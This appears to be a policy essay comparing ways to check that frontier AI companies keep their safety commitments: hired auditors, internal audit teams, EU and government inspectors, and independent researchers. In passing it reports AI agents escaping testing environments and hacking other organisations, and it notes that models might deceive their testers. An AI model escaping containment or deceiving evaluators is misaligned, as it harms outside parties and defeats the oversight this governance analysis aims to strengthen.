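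This argument doesn't apply to commitments that anyone can check, such as a promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date. Where the evidence has to stay private, relying on the auditor's judgment instead of the company's may be an improvement, but the public still has to take that judgment on trust.

One of the first assessments under the new arrangements shows how much trust this can require. METR examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings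 depended on the redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose well between them. Redactions might be less of a problem for a compliance review, because whether a company ran a test before a certain date is less open to interpretation than how fast its research is accelerating.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more fundamentally to verdicts based on private evidence. This criticism comes from within the profession, as Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and wants outside investigators to put more effort into producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists could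 then form their own views, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

Cotra's point is strong against auditors declaring a model safe, because there is no agreed way to measure safety, but weaker against checking whether a company kept a specific promise, such as one to run a named test and delay release if the model fails. Cotra calls verification a valuable role for outside groups but thinks the current enthusiasm for it is premature.

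### Rivals who cannot see each other

Suppose two companies have each built a model that worries them. Each would delay release to do more testing, but only if it knew the other would too, because whichever waits alone will lose customers. Neither can see inside the other, and neither will simply take the other's word, so both may release even though both would prefer that they both wait. If companies really are in this position, they need a checker they both trust.

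Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in 2020 how a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practices and not cutting corners. The question has since become more pressing because some safety frameworks depend on what competitors do. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly in relation to what other companies have released. A company with such a policy might relax its precautions because it wrongly believes that a rival has done so, and an outside review could correct that mistake.

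This is also the argument on which Amodei relies most. His plan for "pacing" AI, or slowing its development enough for safety work to keep up, has three steps:

- Every frontier company admits embedded assessors. They check whether it is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess whether its models, and the way it trains them, are safe.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
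- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls assessors "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". He committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise the same day.

An auditor could let rivals trust each other without showing them each other's secrets. For example, two companies might each promise not to train a model above a certain size until it has passed certain tests. The same auditor, or two auditors using the same standard, would check each company's training records and test results under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would publish only whether each company had kept its promise, so neither would learn how the other trains its models, how much computing power it has or when it plans to release its next product.

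This would help only companies that want to hold back if others do. A company that would release early even if it knew its rival was waiting would have to be deterred by a penalty, and confirmation that the rival was waiting could make it more confident of getting ahead. Outsiders cannot be sure which kind of company the leading ones are. Amodei and Altman have said publicly that they want to slow down, but such statements are easy to make. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. An auditor could show that every company had respected a limit, but not that the limit was fair to companies further behind.

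Cotra also doubts that auditors' verdicts would be enough for competitors. Companies need some detail about each other's safety practices so they can try them. Sharing this privately is legally and socially difficult, so they learn mostly from what others publish. An auditor's published yes or no would give them confidence in a rival but no information about its methods.

### Would an auditor solve the antitrust problem?

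Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement between competitors.

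A joint slowdown could raise at least two antitrust problems, and an auditor helps with only one. Competitors who exchange confidential plans can use them to coordinate prices or releases, and an auditor who shares only a verdict largely removes this danger. But the companies may still have agreed to offer customers less, or to offer it later, and having an outsider check compliance doesn't make that agreement any more lawful. The auditor could even make matters worse. Cartel members also need to know that nobody is cheating, so a plaintiff might argue that the auditor sustains the cartel.

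The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and they infer this from the executives' public statements, so keeping the companies' secrets separate would do little to answer the lawsuit. Companies probably face less legal risk if each makes its own promise, for its own reasons, and hires an auditor to report whether it kept that promise. Amodei's first step takes this approach, but in his second, companies would agree on common limits.

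Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use such guidance to tell companies what an auditor may share with a rival, which would be useful whatever happens to the lawsuit.

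### Boards, insurers and regulators

Directors decide whether to approve a release, insurers decide what to charge, and regulators decide whether to intervene. These decisions depend on whether the AI company keeps its commitments. Most of what these decision-makers know about the company's safety work comes from the people who did it, so they need evidence from someone else to decide well.

Directors belong on this list even though they are in charge. Homewood and colleagues argue that the people who implement a safety framework know far more about it than almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. Employees may also tell an outside reviewer about problems that they have not raised with their superiors. A reviewer could give the board a detailed report and let other employees read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement.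 Homewood and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which both help govern those companies, could receive a similar report.

An insurer that covers damage from AI systems but can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them similar prices, so the careful ones get little reward. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to make audits part of public procurement. Both measures would give companies a commercial reason to accept external audits.

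Regulators could send their own inspectors, but Brundage and colleagues argue that relying entirely on governments would require more technical skill, staff and agility than they may have. However, the precedent Amodei cites for embedded assessors, the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, favors government inspectors. Bank supervisors act for the state, and a bank can't replace them with a firm it prefers. The precedent supports letting outsiders work inside AI companies, but it doesn't show that the companies should hire them.

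### What an audit costs

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviews have drawbacks. The most awkward is security, because a reviewer who sees how a company protects its models could leak the information or store it carelessly. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of third party, not just auditors, and is hard to interpret without knowing how many outsiders had access. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open, showing sensitive documents only in a supervised room and vetting reviewers as they would new staff. A review can also improve security by exposing weaknesses before a thief finds them.

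Reviews also cost money and take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. A bad review may wrongly damage a company's reputation or create a false sense of security. Employees who know an outsider will read their messages may stop writing down their doubts. Some of these costs are the same for a company of any size, so Homewood and colleagues think reviews may be too expensive for smaller developers. The largest companies can afford them. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

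### When would an audit change a company's decision?

An audit can improve compliance in two ways. Some companies break promises by accident, perhaps because a team misreads the safety framework or forgets a deadline, and an auditor can point out the mistake. Others may break a promise because it is profitable, and for them the threat of an audit matters more than the correction.

Suppose breaking a commitment gains a company $10 million, for example by letting it release a model before its rivals. If someone finds out, the company keeps the $10 million but loses $50 million in fines, customers or reputation. The expected cost is the chance of getting caught multiplied by $50 million. A company that cares only about money will comply if this is more than $10 million, so the chance of getting caught has to be above 20%.

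| Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Gain from the breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no audit) | 50 | 5 | 10 | Breaks the promise |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 10 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 40% (audit) | 50 | 20 | 10 | Keeps the promise |
| 40% (audit) | 0 | 0 | 10 | Breaks the promise |

Here the audit changes the company's decision because it raises the chance of getting caught from 10% to 40%. An audit that raised it only to 15% would cost money without changing the decision. At 40%, the audit deters the company only if the loss from getting caught exceeds 25. If the company loses nothing when caught, even an auditor who finds every breach will not deter it.

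Real companies are less calculating than this, and nobody knows the true numbers. The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from other fields. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, but executives weighing a release worth billions may not respond the same way as employees who want to impress a reviewer.

The White House accord makes breaches more likely to be detected but sets no penalty for them, so any loss to the company must come from customers, employees or regulators. These groups cannot react to a breach they never hear about, so an auditor who reports only to management may find a breach without the company facing much consequence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, included auditing and embedded assessors among five principles for legislation, which could set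 the penalty that the accord lacks.

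## The case for checks inside the company

A board that wants to know whether its company keeps its promises can hire an outsider or employ someone to check. Banks and listed companies routinely use employees for this. The argument for relying mainly on employees at AI companies is that they can see nearly everything, are there all year, and can do the checks without sharing secrets outside the company. In the moderate version of this view, employees check first and outsiders then test their work. In the stronger version, a company calls in outsiders only when it can't do the work itself.

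A group of AI providers came close to the stronger version in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, their response to a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when a company lacks the expertise to assess a risk and also can't show that its model is no riskier than those already on the European market. BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed a California bill on AI auditors in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It asked for risk management programmes and impact assessments instead. In an impact assessment, a company works out what harm its own system could do and how to reduce it.

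Neither proposal requires a checker independent of management. The team that builds a system can write its impact assessment, and the AI providers also objected to any rule about "reporting lines and corporate audit functions". A better case for internal checks comes from researchers who want AI companies to audit themselves the way banks do.

### The three lines model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that every AI company should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, like the one in the 2023 expert survey that Schuett led. The paper draws on the three lines model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk.

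The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these would include the researchers who train a model and run the safety tests. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors, who take no part in the work of the first two lines and tell the board whether it is done well. External auditors and government supervisors are outside all three lines.

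Suppose again that a framework promises a test for biological risk before each release. This time the researchers run the test and report a pass. A compliance officer confirms that the report exists and predates the release. An internal auditor then asks which version of the model the researchers tested, and discovers that the released version had a month more training than the tested one. The first two lines did roughly what they were supposed to do, but the company still broke its promise, and the board learns this from the internal auditor.

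Internal audit gives a part-time board a source of information besides the executives. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

Schuett thinks internal auditors could find at least three kinds of problem at an AI developer:

- **Poor model evaluations.** Developers may not test for some abilities at all, and results from a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. The people who build a model often test it too, so they have a reason to play down bad results. A model might also deceive its testers.
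- **Weak security.** Internal auditors could hire outside hackers to look for holes, and check whether the company follows recognised security standards.
- **Superficial compliance with the safety framework.** Some frameworks commit a company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have every reason to decide that the safeguards are fine. Internal auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether anyone had seriously considered the question.

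Auditors inside the company could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could tell someone outside the chain of command without taking confidential information out of the company.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors. AI companies have provided little evidence either way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found few signs that anyone was checking frontier companies' governance or their compliance with safety frameworks. Internal audit teams would also be hard to staff, since Schuett knows of few candidates who understand both AI and internal auditing.

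### Who gets to see the evidence

The best evidence for internal checks is that internal auditors report fewer problems with access. In the 2021 survey reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, no internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical aspects of the system, compared with 58% of auditors on contract and 50% of those with no contract.

Only 12 respondents had worked as internal auditors, 16 as contractors and 11 without a contract, and some may have skipped the question, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages a lot. Still, employees very likely do have better access than outsiders. It is more surprising that auditors with a contract seem to have done no better than those without one. Perhaps journalists and academics choose questions they can answer from the outside, while a contractor has to answer the client's question with whatever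 the client provides.

These figures are also a weaker argument against outsiders than they seem. Employees have access because the company gives it to them, and the company could give a contractor the same access. The AI providers' position paper would instead limit outsiders to API-based methods, which broadly means sending requests to a model and reading its answers, as a customer's software does. A company that insists on this limit can't fairly complain that outsiders don't understand its systems.

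### Would outsiders leak secrets?

The AI providers called white-box access for outsiders a "red line". White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internals, potentially including its weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the weights back.

Homewood and colleagues take this danger seriously. They give the example of Capital One, an American bank, where by their account an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customers' data. (US prosecutors described a former Amazon engineer who scanned for badly configured accounts, so the case may be a poor example of a dishonest reviewer.)

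A compliance review rarely requires the model's weights. Gomez and colleagues sort audit evidence into four types: structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (such as written procedures), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as weights, logs and code). They consider technical evidence essential for testing models and security systems but less critical for auditing governance. To find out whether a company ran a promised test before a release, a reviewer needs to read the dated report and talk to the people who wrote it. A promise to protect the weights from theft is harder to check because the reviewer has to examine the defences, but even then the company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model.

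Companies can also ration access to technical evidence. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Alternatively, employees can read the most sensitive material and answer an outsider's questions about it, which protects the secrets but requires the outsider to trust the answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models largely this way, through the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions.

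The risk of leaks is a good reason to be careful about who tests a model from the inside, but not to keep outsiders from seeing meeting minutes and test reports.

### Cost and delay

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that mandatory outside audits would hurt start-ups and smaller companies most. The bill requiring the audits passed anyway, and the governor signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement covers only frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Such a threshold largely answers the objection about small firms.

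An in-house audit team may cost a small company more than an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues point out that an in-house team has higher fixed costs and takes longer to set up, whereas a company can hire an outside firm quickly and replace it later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, then moved to a mixed team, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

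For large companies, the main burden of a compliance review is the staff time it takes from other work. The AI providers complained that assessing whether they follow their own safety frameworks would "divert critical resources from actual risk mitigation efforts", and wanted the draft code to drop the requirement. This objection applies to any compliance review, since an internal auditor would take up the same engineers' time.

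Waiting for an auditor before every release could be a serious problem for a company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is 40% to 50% of that time. But a compliance review does not have to hold up a release. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: the company can delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in full. The first is the least disruptive, but the auditor may discover a skipped test only when the model already has millions of users.

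Internal auditors cause delays too. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and added weeks or months. Schuett sees some benefit in such a delay because rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Employees still have an advantage over contractors because they can start work long before a release, when a contractor may still be negotiating access.

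### Written findings in court

Companies have some reason to fear that findings will end up in court. Homewood and colleagues warn that if a review shows a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond appropriately, this may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit.

The legal risk applies to any written findings, whether the auditor is internal or external. An internal auditor's memo to the board could be just as damaging in court, and the audits that lawyers blocked in Meredith Whittaker's account from the 2021 study were internal. A company that wants to reduce its legal risk would do better to fix the problems an auditor finds, since the danger Homewood and colleagues describe comes from knowing about a problem and failing to act.

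A company can also reduce the exposure by hiring a law firm as the reviewer. In many countries, legal privilege can then protect the findings from disclosure. The company and its directors can read an honest report without handing it to their opponents, but the public gains nothing if the company uses the privilege to keep the report secret. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. As described, this would more clearly help auditors than a company with a damaging report in its files.

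### Do outsiders understand the system?

Gomez and colleagues think outside firms know too little about a developer's technology and safety culture to easily judge whether a control works in practice or only on paper. Homewood and colleagues compared six types of firm that might do compliance reviews and found none that was strong on everything. They rated evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews, and the Big Four accounting firms the other way round. A company could hire one of each, but this would complicate the contract and cause some confusion about who is responsible for the result.

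Employees know the system better than outsiders do, but an internal auditor who recently moved from the safety team may have to judge controls that he or she helped design. Outside auditors who work for several developers can also notice when one company's normal practice is unusually lax, which is hard to see from inside that company.

Trade associations go further and argue that there are no competent outsiders to hire. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, asked the governor of Illinois to veto the audit bill because "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists". It also warned of "process for process's sake". With SIIA, another trade association, it raised practical objections to a similar provision in Massachusetts (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). BSA had called the auditing ecosystem "immature" a year earlier. Some people outside the industry have similar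 doubts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists third-party audits among the requirements that rely on methods nobody has developed yet.

They are right that the methods are immature, but that is not a reason to prefer insiders. Schuett says that methods for internal audits of frontier AI do not exist either. NetChoice asks how an auditor could decide whether a catastrophic risk is "unreasonable", and whether a 0.1% chance would be acceptable. These are fair questions, but an employee would find them just as hard to answer. The objection, like Cotra's doubts about verdicts on safety, also has less force against checks of specific promises.

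Not all developers share the trade associations' position. BSA's letter listed OpenAI as a member, but in 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* named "independent, objective audits" among the core elements of state AI law. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company also supported bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors. A trade association's letter is therefore an unreliable guide to what its members want, and even less reliable on what their engineers think.

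### Why insiders are not enough

Access is of little use if the company's lawyers would rather not know what an audit would find. Auditors also need their colleagues' cooperation. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an internal audit lead at a social media company said that risk and compliance was both the safest department for the audit team and the worst, because everybody hated working with that department.

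When internal auditors find a problem, the public rarely hears about it. In a well-known exception, headlines in 2018 reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case shows that an internal check can stop a harmful product, but nobody outside knows how many other findings stayed private. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

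A company can also dismiss its own staff. Koch and the other two writers, who between them have worked inside a frontier lab and helped whistleblowers, emphasize OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. None of the dismissed employees was an internal auditor in Schuett's sense. A head of internal audit whom only the board could dismiss would be in a stronger position than a researcher who answers to management.

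However, that protection is only as good as the board. Schuett recalls that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and that some of them had to resign after an outcry from staff and the public. Better information might have helped those directors, but an internal auditor could not have given them the power to act on it. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends using external auditors as well.

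### Outsiders who check the internal auditors

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing internal audit. In the mixed version, an employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The table gives their ratings of how serious each problem would be.

| Problem | In-house team | Mixed team | Outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about independence | Medium | Low | Low |
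| Gaps in expertise or knowledge of the company | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Risk to secrets | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

The mixed team looks best, but this is based on the researchers' judgment rather than measurements. They also note that a mixed team is harder to coordinate and that it can become unclear who is responsible for a finding. The specialists in a mixed team work for the company's head of internal audit, so their findings on accountability commitments may go no further than the board. A mixed team improves internal audit but does not give the public a separate opinion.

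G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, promises in its safety framework to hold annual internal and external audits of whether it complies with the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored G42 at 90% for the use of external auditors but only 25% for internal audit, because the internal auditors would check compliance with the policy and not necessarily whether the company had identified its risks and controlled them. That criticism matters for safety in general, but both audits would check whether G42 keeps its promises, so a disagreement between them would be informative.

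An external auditor could save money by testing the internal auditors' work instead of repeating all of it. Suppose the internal auditors passed all 200 safeguards they checked, but 20 should have failed. An external auditor who rechecks 20 of the 200 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If only two should have failed, the chance is about 19%. Random rechecking is therefore likely to expose a careless internal audit team but could easily miss a single hidden breach. To find that breach, the external auditor would also have to select the most important items, such as the tests behind the latest release, and interview staff without the internal auditors in the room.

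Having an outsider assess the internal auditors' work would answer several of the objections to external audits. The outsider would work mostly from the internal auditors' files, which would take less of the engineers' time and expose fewer secrets, and could publish an opinion on whether the internal audit is reliable without revealing how the models work. It would also give internal auditors some protection, because a manager who pressured them would risk the outsider noticing. The White House accord, with its internal team, external auditor and board committee, contains all the parts of such a system. But under its text the outsider assesses the company's controls, and nobody from outside has to assess the internal team.

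## The case for public inspectors and outsiders with no contract

The White House accord lets each company pick its own external auditor. Some practitioners agree that outsiders should check AI companies but distrust any checker the company picks. Some of them want a public inspector whom the company cannot turn away or replace. Others want to protect the journalists, academics and campaigners who examine AI systems without a contract, and to give them more of the evidence.

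### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has some of the widest powers of any public inspector of AI. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can first demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can tell the developer to fix the problem and, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

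A hired auditor who is refused a file can complain, note the refusal in a report or resign. By contrast, the European Commission can demand the same access as the developer's own employees if an evaluation needs it, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). This can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the inspectors. Otherwise the developer might work out from their activity what they suspected, and prepare its answers.

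The same rules protect the developer's secrets. Experts who work for the Commission have a legal duty of confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. To judge whether they are independent, it considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against evaluators such as METR, which gained much of their experience working with those developers.

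These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't cover every promise an AI company makes. The Commission couldn't act against a company for breaking the White House accord unless the company had also broken the Act. But if a developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission, unlike a private auditor, can make them legally binding and can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them.

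*Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives two grounds for evaluating a model. One is to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The other is to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, but only if the documents it supplied were insufficient. An inspector would therefore normally start with the company's records, which are also the main evidence in a compliance review.

### Four months of European enforcement

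The first real test of these powers came after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. According to people familiar with the matter, formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. So far, the Commission has used only its mildest power against the two companies.

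It may also find that the law doesn't reach this far, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied. Stanciuc's article also gives the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This matters because some of the most important accountability commitments apply before release. In the White House accord, for example, the companies promised to keep their models from breaking into other people's computer systems. If the exemption covers testing, Europe's inspectors could do little about a company that broke this promise in its own laboratory.

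The AI Office may also have too few staff. In May, Christoph called it significantly underresourced and cited a report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Government institutes that need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have more experience of testing frontier models, so public bodies can evidently do technically demanding work. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. In a few cases, government institutes have had deeper access than customers get, including to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents.

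But both institutes have depended on the developers' consent. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, the institute could not compel it to. In this respect the institute was no stronger than a private firm, although it did not need the company's fees. The institutes have also mainly tested models, so their record provides little evidence of how well officials would check whether a company had followed its safety framework.

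### Which audits need an official?

Stein and colleagues looked for an answer in other industries. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. Officials tended to do more of the auditing where:

- accidents could badly hurt people outside the company;
- the risks were poorly understood;
- the evidence was sensitive;
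- checking was expensive;
- the industry had only a few large companies.

In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

Advanced AI looks more like aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model evaluations, especially those that examine a model's internals. But they think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing security and governance, because such audits are well established elsewhere. A compliance review is most like a governance audit, so by their reasoning private firms could check whether companies keep their promises.

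Someone other than the AI company could choose its auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. An auditor appointed by a public body has to do good work to be chosen again, whereas one chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient.

The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. Aviation has a strong safety record, but Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters that too much self-certification and deference to the manufacturer can be catastrophic. A public inspector who relies on the company's own checks may add little protection.

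### The reply in favour of private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits of frontier companies to private organisations because they doubt that most governments can adapt quickly enough or recruit and keep enough experts. Jasmine Wang, for example, led a team at the British institute and later worked at OpenAI.

This argument is stronger for testing models than for reviewing compliance. Stein and colleagues think some model audits need rare skills, unlike audits of governance or security. An official can check whether a test report predates a release without being a leading machine-learning researcher. There are also few frontier developers to inspect. Even so, Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for all its AI auditing, more than the 160 recommended to the AI Office.

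Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power. Governments already regulate AI companies, enforce the law against them and set national security policy. If they did all the auditing too, one institution would have a great deal of control over the technology. Private auditors would spread that control among organisations with different incentives and different ways of failing. This seems a good reason not to rely on officials alone, but it doesn't favour auditors whom the companies choose, because outsiders with no contract would spread power at least as well.

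Brundage and colleagues think a purely private system would be inadequate. They want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence and to punish negligent or misleading audits. Stein and colleagues want private firms to do much of the work. Both groups would accept a private firm as the reviewer of a company's compliance, provided that a public body supervised it. They disagree mainly about the most sensitive tests of models, where Brundage and colleagues give more weight to expertise and speed, and Stein and colleagues to independence and secrecy.

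### Hassabis's proposal for an industry regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would be something between a hired auditor and a public inspector. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes it as a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

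FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines their records and fines or expels those that break the rules. The firms fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay competitive salaries without relying on public budgets. It could also stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, because they would all have the same one.

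Such a body would need legal backing to work like FINRA. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA by law, but without a similar law an AI company could leave as soon as it disliked a finding. The largest companies would also pay most of the fees and could strongly influence the rules. To learn whether companies had kept promises that model tests don't cover, the body would need the power to examine records, as FINRA does, as well as test models.

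Elon Musk suggested in September that AI companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skills and a strong motive to find faults. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor reading their incident reports.

### What outsiders found at Facebook

Public inspectors can fail to test for important problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition programs for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for people of different races. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), NIST began measuring this only after *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis programs by researchers with no contract. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

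Raji and colleagues argue that laws and proposals on AI auditing focus on audits that companies commission and control, and neglect the outsiders who have uncovered some of the worst harms. These outsiders choose their own questions, often starting from the complaints of people a system has hurt, such as tenants or job applicants. These people are not the company's customers, and its own auditors may never consult them.

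In one of their examples, Facebook had said that its advertising system would no longer discriminate against minority users in job and housing adverts, but repeated audits by outsiders showed that it still did. The company's public statements gave no hint of this, so without the audits people would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. The example also supports checking a promise more than once.

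Outsiders who study Facebook's adverts take a legal risk. Researchers at New York University, a different group from those who exposed the discrimination, collected data on how the company's algorithm delivered adverts, and Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist order. Instagram, which Facebook owns, threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaigners who had been investigating it. Companies may have legitimate reasons to object to some data collection, such as their users' privacy. But a small research group can rarely afford to defend itself in court, so even a weak legal threat may end a project.

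Outsiders could test Facebook's promise about discriminatory adverts because the adverts appear on users' screens. They can also test whether a frontier company's released model refuses dangerous requests, but they usually can't tell from outside whether the company skipped a safety test.

### Protection and access for outsiders

Deborah Raji, the lead researcher on *Outsider Oversight*, has proposed a way for outsiders to see more. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes three parts:

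- A national system would collect reports of harm from AI, so that auditors know where to look.
- An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits.
- A regulator would arrange for certified auditors to get data from companies.

Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as the regulator because it already has legal powers to obtain information and could share its access with outside auditors. The auditors would then have some of the advantages of a public inspector without working for the government.

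Companies can give auditors access without handing over their software. In NIST's facial recognition tests, companies run their own models through a special interface, so NIST can measure the results without taking possession of the models. Raji and colleagues would also withdraw certification from an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored security rules. They want certification to be open to campaign groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, who may favour new questions over those that matter to the people affected.

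The scheme would work for AI companies' safety promises only if the regulator could pass on records such as dated test reports, not just data about a system's outputs. It would also make outsiders somewhat less independent. A journalist who needs a certificate from a board has to keep the board satisfied, and a future government could appoint a board that disliked critical journalists. Legal protection for people who investigate without special access would carry less of this risk.

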